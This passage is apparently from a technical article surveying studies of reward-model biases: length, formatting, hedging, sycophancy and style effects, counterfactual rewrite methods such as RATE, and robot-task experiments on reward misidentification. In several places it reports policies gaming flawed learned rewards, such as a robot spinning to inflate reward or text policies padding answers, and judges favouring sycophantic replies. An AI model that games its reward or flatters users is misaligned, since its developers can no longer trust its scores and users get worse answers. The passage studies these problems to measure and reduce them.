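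Another experiment used random pairing to add 25% more data. Each extra pair consisted of a prompt's own losing answer, labelled as preferred, and a winning answer to a different prompt, labelled as rejected. In the table, each accuracy is followed by the correlation between score and length.

| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5% (0.72) | 70% (0.55) | 80% (0.67) |
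| Balanced by length | 52.6% (−0.13) | 61.9% (−0.09) | 73.1% (0.62) |
| With random pairing | 62.5% (0.35) | 72.6% (0.37) | 80% (0.43) |

On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation with length but left the model barely better than guessing. Part of the loss arose because the test pairs were not balanced, so ignoring length meant losing a cue that still worked there. But the original model had beaten the length rule by about 6 points, so it must have learned something besides length, most of which the balanced model seems to have lost. Balancing also discards at least a tenth of the WebGPT pairs, which probably contributed to the loss.

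The result was better on Stack, where the correlation with length nearly disappeared and accuracy stayed well above chance. That model had therefore learned to recognise something besides length in technical answers.

RLCD is harder to explain, because the correlation between length and reward hardly changed after balancing. Singhal and colleagues thought this suggests that reward models can still fall back on easy features. But the losing RLCD answers came from a model instructed to be unhelpful, so they probably contain less information even at equal length. A reward model trained on the balanced pairs could have learned to reward information, and among eight new responses, the longer ones probably contain more of it. The correlation can't show which explanation is right, but testing the reward model on counterfactual pairs with padded answers would.

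Of the changes Singhal and colleagues made to the training data, only random pairing lowered the correlation with length everywhere without reducing accuracy. They chose it as a general way to make the model more robust, and it has no explicit link to length. It trains the model to favor responses that answer the prompt, a content cue that identifies the preferred response in every added pair. It may also counteract length bias directly. Losing answers tend to be shorter than winning ones, so the preferred response in an added pair will often be the shorter one.

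Singhal and colleagues found that a larger model, Llama 2 13B, improved accuracy only slightly. Developers have since changed both the data and the models, and several current reward models trained on curated data penalise verbose answers.

### How few biased pairs it takes

Balancing shows what happens when developers remove a cue from the data. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) instead added a cue in known amounts.

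They started with UltraFeedback pairs whose quality ratings differed clearly and deleted every example that contained the format under study, either bold text or lists. This left 71,600 pairs. They then added a small number of counterfactual pairs, in which the preferred response had the format and the rejected response was the same text with the format removed. They trained a reward model from Llama 3 8B Instruct on each mixture for one pass. They tested it on 200 new counterfactual pairs for each format and counted how often the formatted version scored higher, treating ties as half a win.

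| Biased pairs added, as a share of the data | Bold version scores higher | List version scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% (about 100 pairs) | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% (about 250 pairs) | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% (about 500 pairs) | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% (about 1,000 pairs) | not reported | 79.5% |

About a hundred pairs favoring lists, in a set of more than 70,000, were enough to produce a clear preference for lists, and five hundred favoring bold text produced a strong preference for bold. When Zhang and colleagues added both kinds at once, the model preferred bold text 83% of the time and lists 80% of the time.

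This result is consistent with the earlier illustration, in which cues that appeared in 1% of pairs gained weight very slowly. The two versions of each test response differ only in format, so even a tiny positive weight on lists makes the list version win. A win rate of 77.5% shows that the model favours lists fairly consistently, but not by how much. A small preference might never outweigh a serious difference in quality, but it would still matter in fine-tuning, because a policy can add bullet points far more easily than it can improve its reasoning.

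The conditions also made the preference unusually easy to learn. Zhang and colleagues had deleted all the other examples with the format, so no pair in the data favoured an answer without it over one with it. Each added pair differed only in format, so format was all the model could learn from it. In ordinary data, a list sometimes loses to a paragraph, and the two answers also differ in many other ways. A developer who accidentally mixes in 500 one-sided pairs, for example from a single source with a strong house style, would probably see a weaker effect than the one in the table.

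The reward model in the first row was trained on pairs with no bold text, but it still preferred the bold version 57.5% of the time. With 200 test pairs, that is just outside the range expected from chance. If the preference is real, it may have come from the language model that Zhang and colleagues started from, which already used bold text and lists heavily in its answers.

### What the pretrained model contributes

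A reward model starts as a language model with its own writing habits, and training on preferences may not erase them. The clearest evidence comes from a study of values, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026). In the study, ten leading reward models built on either Llama or Gemma scored every token in the vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Those built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and those built on Gemma to words about relationships, such as "love".

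To check that the base model was responsible, new reward models were trained from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with the same preference pairs and settings. The gap between the two models was widest at the start. In training on 77,000 Skywork pairs, it narrowed for about the first third and never closed. With a different dataset, the two models came close together after roughly 100,000 pairs, but reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000.

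Christian and colleagues assume that the same doesn't hold for style, remarking that fine-tuning on human feedback deals effectively with style and tone, but they didn't test this. One of their results hints that the starting models differ in formatting. They compared the probabilities that the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma and Llama gave to each possible one-word answer. The token that most distinguished Gemma from Llama was the double asterisk that begins bold text, ahead of "Love". This result concerns what the models write, and a reward model built on Gemma might not reward bold text more. For values, however, the difference in writing came with a difference in rewards.

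*RewardBench 2* (2025), a newer benchmark for reward models, provides more direct evidence about style. It found that reward models rank responses from their own base model, or a close relative, slightly higher than other reward models do. The effect remained when reward models were separated by training data. Training data also mattered: models trained on preferences from the Tulu project favoured Tulu's responses more than models trained on Skywork's preferences did. However, this comparison doesn't separate the recognisable style of a model's responses from their typical content and mistakes.

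*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) studied whether small changes to the opening words of a query shift a reward model's preferences. The base models differed when asked to choose between two answers, but after training on the same preferences, the reward models behaved much alike. The paper concludes that these biases come mainly from preference training.

The gradient may explain why the studies disagree. Each training step changes the weights only along directions in which the winning and losing responses differ. If winners consistently have more of a feature than losers, or consistently less, across many pairs, training can override the base model's habits, and reward models with different bases end up similar. The base model's habits can survive if the pairs seldom differ in a feature, or if the winner has more of it about as often as the loser. A large share of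 ordinary pairs differ in length and use of lists, so the preference data probably matter most for those features. The base model may have more influence on rarer features, such as a particular emoji or phrase.

Current reward models fit this only loosely. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested three that share the Skywork-Reward-V2 training procedure but start from different language models. It measured how often each one favoured agreeing with a user who had suggested a wrong answer, using only questions that the reward model got right when the user made no suggestion. The rate was 31% for the model built on Llama 3.1 8B, 24% for the one built on Qwen3 8B and 43% for the one built on Qwen3 0.6B. The two Qwen models differ more from each other than the two larger models do, so here the size of the base model seems to matter more than its family. That agrees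 with the calculation in which a noisier reading of quality leads to more reliance on other cues, although the comparison is rough because each model faced a different set of questions.

Christian and colleagues have published matched reward models that differ only in their base model, which would allow a cleaner test. Developers could use them to score padded and unpadded versions of the same answers, or versions with and without bold text. Any difference in the size of the bias would then come from the base model.

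## Measuring the bias, and what tests of current reward models find

Many reward models give longer answers higher scores on average, but this doesn't show that length itself raises the score. Testing whether it does requires counterfactual pairs that differ in length. Three recent audits made such pairs, and their conclusions seem to conflict. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) suggested that much of the reported length bias may come from poor measurement. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models choose verbose answers far more often than people do, and Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models penalise verbosity. Differences in which models they tested and what they compared explain much of the apparent conflict.

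### Why a correlation is not enough

The easiest measurement takes a set of scored responses, divides them into long and short, and subtracts one average from the other:

naive estimate = average score of long responses − average score of short responses.

Any confound affects the estimate of length bias. If the long responses happen to be more accurate or have fewer typos, the estimate can be positive even for a reward model that ignores length.

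Scores also aren't comparable across prompts. If the prompts with high scores tend to call for long answers, score and length will rise together in a set that mixes prompts, even if length makes no difference within any prompt. Singhal and colleagues avoided this by measuring the correlation within each prompt, but that doesn't remove the confounds that remain within a prompt.

What one wants to know is how the score would change if only the length changed. Statisticians call this the average treatment effect:

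average of r(x, y_long) − r(x, y_short),

where y_long and y_short form a perfect counterfactual pair. The treatment effect predicts what a policy can gain by padding. A correlation within prompts still has a use, since it predicts whether best-of-n will tend to pick longer answers, for whatever reason.

### Rewriting an answer twice

Ordinary data contain only one version of each answer, but a language model can write a longer or shorter one. Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to change only the length of each answer. GPT-4o also made other changes, such as correcting typos nearly every time. A reward model that penalizes typos would then score the rewrite higher whatever its length.

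RATE, short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators, deals with this by rewriting every response twice. GPT-4o first changes the length and then changes it back, and the comparison is between the two rewrites, leaving out the original. If Re(y, long) is a rewrite of y that makes it long, the effect for one response is

r(Re(y, long)) − r(Re(Re(y, long), short)) if y was short,

r(Re(Re(y, short), long)) − r(Re(y, short)) if y was long,

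and the estimate is the average over all responses. GPT-4o has corrected the typos in both rewrites, so the corrections no longer affect the difference. Averaging over only the short responses gives the effect of lengthening short answers, which can differ from the effect of length among answers that were long to begin with.

Reber and colleagues proved that the estimate is right on average under two assumptions. One is that the side effects of a rewrite follow the same distribution in both directions, so that GPT-4o is no more likely to fix a typo when it lengthens an answer than when it shortens one. The other is that the score is a sum,

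r = u(length, fixed properties) + v(side effects),

where the fixed properties are those that rewriting never touches, such as the topic. The difference between the two rewrites is then u(long) − u(short), plus v(s₁) − v(s₂), where s₁ and s₂ are the side effects in the two rewrites. The v terms cancel on average. With a single rewrite, one of the v terms would belong to the original answer, typos included, and the two wouldn't cancel.

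To test RATE on a case with a known answer, Reber and colleagues added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then estimated how much the initial vowel affects the score from FsfairX, a reward model based on Llama 3. The true effect should be about zero. One review with typos in 30% of its words, opening "It wsa great", scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to open with "Great", then rewrote that version to open with "It was great", and both rewrites scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that the initial vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero. Across all the reviews, the naive and single-rewrite estimates moved further from zero as the researchers added more typos, but the RATE estimate stayed close to zero.

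In another test, Reber and colleagues replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier, since length should hardly affect whether a review counts as positive. They resampled the reviews so that a growing share of the long ones were positive. The naive estimate changed sharply, the single-rewrite estimate was near zero but became steadily more negative, and the RATE estimate didn't change.

### How much of the length effect remains

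Reber and colleagues then measured the effect of length on the scores of FsfairX, ArmoRM and OffsetBias, reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench. They used film reviews and ELI5, a collection of Reddit answers that explain things simply. Across the reward models, the naive estimates were much larger than the RATE estimates, so the researchers said that length bias "may actually be mainly an artifact" of naive evaluation.

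NCSOFT, a Korean games company, designed OffsetBias to remove several biases of FsfairX, including its length bias. According to the RATE estimates, OffsetBias reduced the length bias less than it had appeared to, and it may have started to penalise complexity.

The researchers printed ArmoRM scores for eight randomly drawn ELI5 answers, which illustrate how a single rewrite can overstate the effect of length. One answer, an uncapitalised note on the controls of early shooting games, scored 0.117. Its longer rewrite scored 0.155, and the version shortened again scored 0.147. The gain from length is therefore 0.038 when measured with a single rewrite, but 0.007 with the double rewrite. In all eight examples, the longer version scored higher when the original was compared with the first rewrite, by 0.019 on average. Between the two rewrites, the longer version won five times and lost three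 times, with an average gain of 0.002. Eight answers are too few to estimate the effect, but in these eight, most of the apparent gain came from something other than the difference in length.

But RATE may understate the effect of length, because shortening doesn't always undo lengthening. Another of the eight answers was a terse list of the advantages of solid-state drives. After both rewrites, its first point had grown from a few words into an explanation that mentioned hard drives and compact devices. If the shortened version is still longer than the original, the two rewrites differ less in length than they should. The assumption about side effects is also less plausible for length than for typos. Lengthening tends to add information and shortening tends to remove it, so the effect RATE measures may partly reflect information rather than length.

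### Reward models and people on the same pairs

RATE measures how a reward model responds to a property, but people may respond to it in the same way. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore had annotators and reward models judge the same counterfactual pairs, using the double rewrite to make 100 pairs for each of five properties. The properties were length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (validating the user's view and echoing the user's language) and vagueness (making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones).

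The four reward models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters and were all trained on version 0.2 of the Skywork data, from 2024. The prompts for length, structure and jargon were one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena. The prompts for sycophancy were questions in which the user expresses an opinion, for example on whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. The prompts for vagueness were questions about language-processing research, and three of the researchers judged those pairs because the task needed expertise.

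Bharadwaj and colleagues defined two measures:

- Skew is the share of pairs in which a judge prefers the version with more of the property.
- Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the reward model and the majority of human judges prefer different versions.

A skew above 50% isn't necessarily a fault, because people may have the same preference. The reward models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs and people in 33.7%, so the models disagreed with people in at least a quarter of the length pairs. For jargon, the models' skew was 47.5%, but people chose the jargon only 20.9% of the time, so a test that looked only for skews above 50% would have missed this difference.

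Models picked the structured answer 89.5% of the time, the highest skew of the five, but their miscalibration there was the lowest, at 12.6%. Both figures follow from a preference that people share. If models and people had each independently picked the structured version 89.5% of the time, they would have disagreed on only 19% of pairs. For jargon, independent choices at the observed rates would give 49% disagreement, and the actual figure was above 50%, so the models' choices on those pairs did not help predict which version people would prefer.

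Across all five properties, the reward models' preferences differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases. Some of this must be noise in the human labels. The researchers measured agreement among the three annotators by counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds, so the lowest possible value is 66.7%. Agreement on length was 71.9%, so only about one in six length votes was unanimous. Agreement on vagueness was 85.7%, so the miscalibration there, also above 50%, is harder to attribute to noise. Those annotators were researchers in the field, though, and other readers might be less bothered by a broad answer.

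Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the difference in each property between the two versions with which version was chosen. The average correlation over the five properties was −0.12 for people, who mildly disliked these properties on the whole, and +0.36 for the reward models, which fairly consistently gave higher scores to responses with more of them. These averages combine different cases, since people liked lists and disliked jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models amplify weak tendencies in the labels, as Singhal's reward models did with length.

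The same audit included three language models prompted to choose the better answer: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Developers use such judges to label preference pairs. The three judges chose the sycophantic version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, against about 50% for people, while the reward models chose it less often than people did. Prompted judges also differ in whether they prefer longer or shorter answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five of them on pairs in which one answer had extra filler. Three preferred the longer answer, with scores from +0.24 to +0.44 on a scale where zero means no preference. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude leaned towards the shorter answer at −0.12. When the shorter answer was truncated, all five correctly preferred the complete one in at least 88% of cases. Reward models trained on labels from different judges may therefore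 learn opposite length biases.

### Newer reward models that penalise padding

Fein and colleagues tested newer reward models on questions with a definite right answer, so that nobody had to judge quality. They had Llama 3.1 8B solve grade-school maths problems 100 times each, then picked one correct and one incorrect solution per problem. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same language model then rewrote each correct solution to be much more verbose, averaging 477 words. A reward model that scores solutions by correctness should score the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often before and after the rewrite.

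None of the five did. The table gives the share of problems on which each reward model preferred the correct solution. It also gives two correlations between score and length, one across all responses in RewardBench 2 and one among 64 responses to the same open-ended prompt, averaged over 512 AlpacaEval prompts.

| Reward model | Correct solution concise | Correct solution verbose | Correlation across RewardBench 2 | Correlation within prompts |
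|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Allen Institute for AI, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.37 | −0.06 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.47 | 0.09 |

The DeBERTa model could not tell the correct solution from the incorrect one when the two were of similar length, but it chose the correct one 84% of the time when that one was longer. Its apparent success on verbose solutions is therefore just length bias. The four newer models were good at recognising the correct solution when it was concise, but their accuracy fell by 7.5 to 25 percentage points when it was verbose. The model from the Allen Institute for AI preferred the incorrect solution 19% of the time when the correct one was concise and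 44% of the time when it was verbose.

Fein and colleagues call this overcorrection. The developers of the newer models curated their training data to stop the models rewarding verbosity, and seem to have taught them to penalise it. The penalty does harm when it makes a model score a short wrong solution above a longer correct one. If it only broke ties between two correct solutions, it would be harmless, and many readers would welcome it, since few people want 477 words on a grade-school problem.

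Across RewardBench 2, length and score are positively correlated for all five models, including the four that penalise padding, presumably because better answers in that benchmark tend to be longer or because prompts that call for long answers get higher scores. These correlations alone would therefore have been misleading. The correlations within prompts are much smaller. On maths problems, they were between −0.02 and +0.03 for the newer models, which hardly favoured either long or short solutions among those a language model wrote without any instruction about length.

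The penalty on verbose solutions may therefore apply only to extreme length, or may partly be a reaction to something else in the rewrite. Fein and colleagues rewrote each solution once and compared the rewrite with an unrewritten incorrect solution, which is the single-rewrite design that Reber and colleagues warn about. If Llama 3.1 8B wrote clumsy prose or introduced a mistake while expanding a solution, the resulting loss would look like a penalty on length. Shortening the verbose solutions again and comparing the two versions would separate these explanations.

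### Fitting the three audits together

The three results on length don't contradict each other, because the audits differed in the reward models they tested and in what they measured.

| Audit | Reward models | Comparison | Result for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reber and colleagues | FsfairX, ArmoRM and OffsetBias | Two GPT-4o rewrites, one longer | Effect much smaller than the naive estimate |
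| Bharadwaj and colleagues | Four trained on Skywork data from 2024 | Two GPT-4o rewrites, one longer | Longer version wins 60.1% of pairs, against 33.7% among people |
| Fein and colleagues | One from 2023 and four newer ones | Incorrect solution against a correct one, concise or padded | The 2023 model rewards padding and the newer ones penalise it |

Reber and colleagues measured the size of the effect relative to the variation in scores across responses. Bharadwaj and colleagues counted how often the longer version won, regardless of the margin. A small effect can produce their win rate of 60.1%. If the score differences within pairs follow a normal distribution, that rate corresponds to an average gain of about a quarter of their standard deviation. Two versions of one answer usually differ less in score than two unrelated answers do, so this gain can be small relative to the variation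 across responses. With 100 pairs, 60.1% is also only about two standard errors above an even split. The evidence for a difference between the models and the people is much stronger than the evidence that these models favour length in absolute terms.

The newer models that Fein and colleagues tested also had different training data. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models replaced the generation that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, so a mild preference for length may have become a penalty between the two generations. However, nobody ran both generations through the same test, and a padded maths solution differs from a slightly longer answer to a general question. The within-prompt correlations on open-ended prompts are still slightly positive for all three Skywork-Reward-V2 models, so a single reward model can apparently favour somewhat longer answers to ordinary questions and penalise heavy padding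 in maths.

The audits also used different standards for what counts as a bias. Reber and colleagues reported the effect of length without saying what it ought to be, Bharadwaj and colleagues compared it with human choices, and Fein and colleagues required that length not affect the choice between a right and a wrong answer. None of them took into account how much detail the user had asked for. *BiasReducer* (2026) does so with an audit prompt that instructs a language model to flag verbosity only when a response is substantially longer than the request warrants, and to flag flattery and confidence only when they don't serve the user. This standard is closer to what developers care about, but it depends on how the language model assesses what the request warrants.

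### Hedging and agreement

Fein and colleagues also tested whether tone can outweigh correctness. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of answers to questions from four benchmarks covering maths, general knowledge and reasoning. When only the correct answer had this hedge, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points on average. The drop was 9.4 points for the DeBERTa model, which was less accurate to begin with, and between 22.6 and 30.6 points for the four newer ones.

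Reward models should score a wrong answer higher when it expresses doubt, but they nearly always penalised doubt there too. Skywork-Reward-V2 on Llama 3.1 8B scored the hedged version of a wrong maths answer higher in only 0.7% of cases. Across five models and four benchmarks, the hedged version scored higher more than half the time in only one of the twenty combinations.

On the maths benchmark, the four newer models preferred the direct version of the correct answer to the hedged one at least 99% of the time, even on questions where they had ranked a wrong answer highest. This is evidence against the explanation that the models penalise hedging because they can identify the correct answer. Fein and colleagues then appended "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to the answers and checked whether a reward model preferred a higher level on the questions it got right. The correlation was 0.35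 for the best model and zero for DeBERTa.

This fits the preference data described earlier, in which some annotators marked answers down for expressing uncertainty and others missed errors in assertive answers. But these tests always used the same stock phrase as the hedge, placed before very short answers, so the penalty may not be the same size for a medical answer that says which part of the advice is uncertain and why.

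The three Skywork models favored a user's wrong suggestion in 24% to 43% of cases, compared with 58% for the Allen Institute's model and 63% for DeBERTa. When the suggestion was right, the Allen Institute's model favored it 99.6% of the time. Much of its apparent skill at confirming correct suggestions may be a tendency to favor any suggestion.

This does not necessarily contradict the finding of Bharadwaj and colleagues that reward models are slightly less sycophantic than people, because their pairs added validating language to answers about matters of opinion, where no version was false. A reward model could give no extra credit for compliments and still score a user's wrong answer too generously, so developers would need to test for the two separately.

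### Sensitivity to the style of particular language models

Each language model has recognisable habits of wording, and a reward model might reward some of them. Fein and colleagues tested for this using 4,800 responses from 24 language models. They calculated the log-probability per byte that each of ten language models assigned to each response. Because some responses are predictable for any language model, they subtracted the median value for the other nine. A high result means that the text is unusually typical of the model being measured. They correlated this difference with the reward model's score.

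The correlations were weak on average, between 0.08 and 0.12 in absolute size for each reward model, but some were larger. Text typical of Qwen2.5 7B scored higher with all five reward models (correlations from 0.18 to 0.37). Text typical of the two Llama 2 chat models scored lower with the three Skywork models and higher with DeBERTa. Squaring the largest correlation suggests that this kind of familiarity accounts for at most about 14% of the variation in score ranks.

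These are correlations in ordinary responses, so the earlier caveats about naive estimates apply. Text that resembles Qwen2.5's may be better, or have more headings. The result for DeBERTa supports this explanation, since a reward model from 2023 cannot have learned to recognise a language model released in 2024. The reward models also did not consistently favour text typical of their own base models. The smallest Skywork model, based on Qwen3 0.6B, gave slightly lower scores to text typical of Qwen3 0.6B, with a correlation of −0.05. The slight preference for related models that *RewardBench 2* reported may therefore come from something other than wording.

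### Style against substance

Benchmarks can test style and correctness together by making them conflict. *RM-Bench* (2024) does this with pairs of better and worse answers. The better answer has the more elaborate style in the easy split, the worse answer has it in the hard split, and neither does in the normal split. *RM-Bench* tested nearly 40 reward models and found that even the best struggled to beat chance when style favoured the wrong answer. It also found that models trained with DPO did better than standard reward models, but Razin and colleagues mostly found the opposite for paraphrased and translated responses.

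Those results describe the reward models of 2024. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) reports more recent figures for three reward models on the same benchmark. One of them, GRM, has 2 billion parameters and is also among the four models that Bharadwaj and colleagues audited. Another, INF-ORM, has 70 billion parameters and still led the original RewardBench in December 2025.

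| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM (2B) | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% |
| FsfairX | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% |
| INF-ORM (70B) | 92.8% | 79.7% | 52.4% |

The models' accuracy was near 50% on the hard split because their preference for style roughly cancelled their preference for the better answer. They weren't guessing, since the same models were right about 70% to 80% of the time when style was equal. As a rough estimate, if score differences are normally distributed with the same spread in each split, INF-ORM's accuracy of 79.7% on the normal split means that being the better answer adds 0.83 standard deviations to the score difference. The other two splits imply that the more elaborate style adds about 0.7. For GRM, the estimated effect of style is slightly larger than that of quality.

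Shinoda and colleagues give the example of a question about why leaves change colour in autumn. The correct answer explains that the green pigment fades and other pigments show through. A longer answer with bold text attributes the change to an "autumn hormone" that doesn't exist. FsfairX scored the false answer at −3.031 and the correct one at −3.047. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that difference implies only a 50.4% chance of preferring the false answer, but best-of-n would still pick it over the correct one.

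This weakness may not show up on ordinary benchmark pairs. Shinoda and colleagues split the RewardBench pairs by whether the preferred answer was the longer one. FsfairX was right on 95.1% of pairs when the preferred answer was longer and 77.9% when it wasn't, which is consistent with a length bias. The accuracy of GRM and INF-ORM differed by only about one percentage point between the two groups. By that test they have almost no length bias, yet both scored about 40 points lower on the hard split of RM-Bench than on the easy one. RM-Bench varies formatting as well as length, and its wrong answers differ only subtly from the right ones, so style can more easily determine which answer scores higher. None of the three models belongs to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, which might do better on the hard split if its training has reduced its preference for elaborate answers, and worse on the easy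 split if the training overcorrected.

The same benchmark can also detect overcorrection. For comparison, Shinoda and colleagues tried a method that estimates the trend of score against length and subtracts it. Applied to FsfairX, it raised accuracy on the hard split from 49.8% to 80.1% and lowered it on the easy split from 88.4% to 59.6%, so the corrected scores favoured the plainer answers. The average over the three splits stayed at 71.3%, so a developer who looked only at the average would have missed the reversal. Fein and colleagues, citing *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), warn that correcting a single bias tends to redirect it to another property, because the surface features in preference data are correlated.

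## Learned features compared with hand-engineered features

Hand-engineered features let a developer exclude length as a feature and leave only a few weights to fit and interpret. Go and colleagues argued that features chosen for their meaning also give a policy less to exploit.

To test the benefit of having few weights, researchers trained two reward models at a time on separate halves of the same data, with 10,000 preference pairs in each half. One model chose the best of up to 256 responses, and the other scored the choice. With standard reward models, the two models' scores for the chosen response diverged as the number of responses grew. With hand-engineered features, the scores stayed close, and this took only about 500 preference pairs of training data.

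Agreement between two models trained on separate halves of a dataset shows that the fit doesn't depend on accidents of sampling, but the fit may still be biased. Longer answers tend to win in both halves, so the models can agree perfectly and share a length bias.

### A test with a known reward

Unlike with text, researchers can say for certain which features are irrelevant in a simulated robot task, because the true reward is a short formula. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) uses such tasks to study what goes wrong when a network learns a reward from pairwise choices.

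For each pair of robot movements, a program labelled the movement with the higher true reward as preferred. A small network then learned a reward from 52,326 such pairs under the Bradley–Terry model. Reinforcement learning trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on test pairs | Success rate, policy trained on learned reward | Success rate, policy trained on true reward |
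|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher: move the arm's tip to a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding: bring food to a person's mouth | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching: scratch a spot on an arm | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In Reacher, the robot folded its arm and spun. Faster rotation was correlated with slightly higher reward in the training movements, and the network had given it a small positive weight. The policy then spun so much faster than anything in the training data that rotation's contribution to the learned reward outweighed everything else. The learned reward was 45.0 for the spinning policy and 3.4 for the competent one, so the fault was in the reward rather than in the reinforcement learning.

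Some of the strongest evidence for choosing inputs by hand comes from Tien and colleagues' work on Reacher, where the true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the force applied. Eight of the 13 numbers the network received, including the rotation speeds, were irrelevant. Performance improved drastically when the researchers removed all eight, and it got worse as they left more of them in.

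Removing irrelevant inputs couldn't fix the error in Feeding, because the error involved the spoon's position, which is relevant to the task. Nearly every training movement approached the mouth from the front, so the network learned to reward a lower signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller distance. The robot therefore pushed the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

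Leaving out a relevant input was worse. In a version of Feeding where the reward model received no information about the food, the success rate fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy without that information succeeded 99% of the time when trained on the true reward, so the missing information mattered only for learning the reward.

Itch Scratching requires the robot to touch the right spot, move a minimum distance between contacts and press no harder than a set limit. The network's inputs included all the numbers needed to determine whether these conditions were met, but it never learned to do so, even with more data, a larger network and no irrelevant inputs. Performance rose sharply once the researchers did the hard part themselves by adding a single yes-or-no input called "scratched".

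### What carries over to text

Length plausibly behaves like rotation speed in Reacher, because the longer response is preferred slightly more often than not and a policy can push length far beyond the range in the preference data. Length can also behave like the spoon's position in Feeding, since some detail is part of a good answer. Hosking's crowdworkers rated longer answers higher only up to a point. Beyond that point, a constant positive weight on length or detail will be wrong, even if someone chose the feature carefully.

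A reward model whose hand-engineered features cover readability and relevance but omit factual accuracy can't directly assess accuracy. Whether an argument supports its conclusion may be hard to learn from preference labels, but a prompted language model can supply a score for it as a feature.

However, the simplest remedy in the robot experiments was to delete the separate input for rotation speed. This has no equivalent for a standard reward model, because any network that takes an answer as input also receives its length. A reward model for text also starts from a language model that may already represent correctness well, rather than from random weights as the robots' reward networks did.

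On the other hand, the robot labels were unusually clean. Tien and colleagues also simulated a judge who sometimes chose at random in close cases. This mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs, far less noise than human labels contain. Test accuracy stayed high, but the resulting policies became much worse.

### A direct comparison on text

Go and colleagues compared the two designs on 20,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and 20,000 from SHP, a collection of Reddit answers. For each test prompt, a small language model, Flan-T5-Large, generated 16 answers, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. Claude 2 then compared that answer with one drawn at random from the same 16. A reward model that selected at random would win 50% of these comparisons. The figures after ± are standard errors over ten repetitions. They ran the GPT-3.5 version only once.

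| Reward model | HH-RLHF | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-engineered features, scored by GPT-3.5 | 81.0% | 67.2% |
| Hand-engineered features, scored by Flan-T5-XL | 74.2% ± 3.4 | 58.0% ± 4.5 |
| Standard, trained from Flan-T5-XL | 58.8% ± 3.0 | 56.4% ± 3.7 |
| Standard, DeBERTa trained on more data | 82.9% ± 5.0 | 61.9% ± 6.0 |

The two middle rows make the fairest comparison, because both reward models used the same language model and the same pairs. The model with hand-engineered features was 15 percentage points ahead on HH-RLHF, a gap of more than three standard errors. On SHP it was less than 2 points ahead, well within the error.

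The last row suggests that the advantage depends on how much data the standard model is trained on. The DeBERTa models learned their features from larger preference collections, and on HH-RLHF the DeBERTa model did about as well as the best model with hand-engineered features. That model, from OpenAssistant, is probably the 2023 model whose length bias Fein and colleagues later measured. If so, a reward model can do very well on this test and still favor padded responses.

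The improvement over the standard reward model may come mostly from prompting a language model, rather than from choosing a list of features. When Go and colleagues used only the "helpfulness" score from Flan-T5-XL, the win rate on HH-RLHF was 70.7%, compared with 75.4% for the six most important features and 74.2% for all 14. One general question therefore accounts for most of the improvement. The researchers suggest that they had too little preference data to train a standard model well, while a prompted model can draw on what it learned in pretraining. If so, the experiment mostly compares prompting with fine-tuning on a small dataset.

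The judge also complicates the comparison, because a judge told to value detail will tend to favour a reward model that values detail. Go and colleagues prompted Claude 2 to rate helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, all of which have close counterparts among the 13 features. They chose Claude because it had played no part in scoring the features, and they acknowledge the lack of human judges as a limitation.

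The answers were also often very short. One reply to a question about why Lucifer is called the morning star was just "angel". When answers are this short, more detail is nearly always an improvement, so the comparison can't show how either design handles padding.

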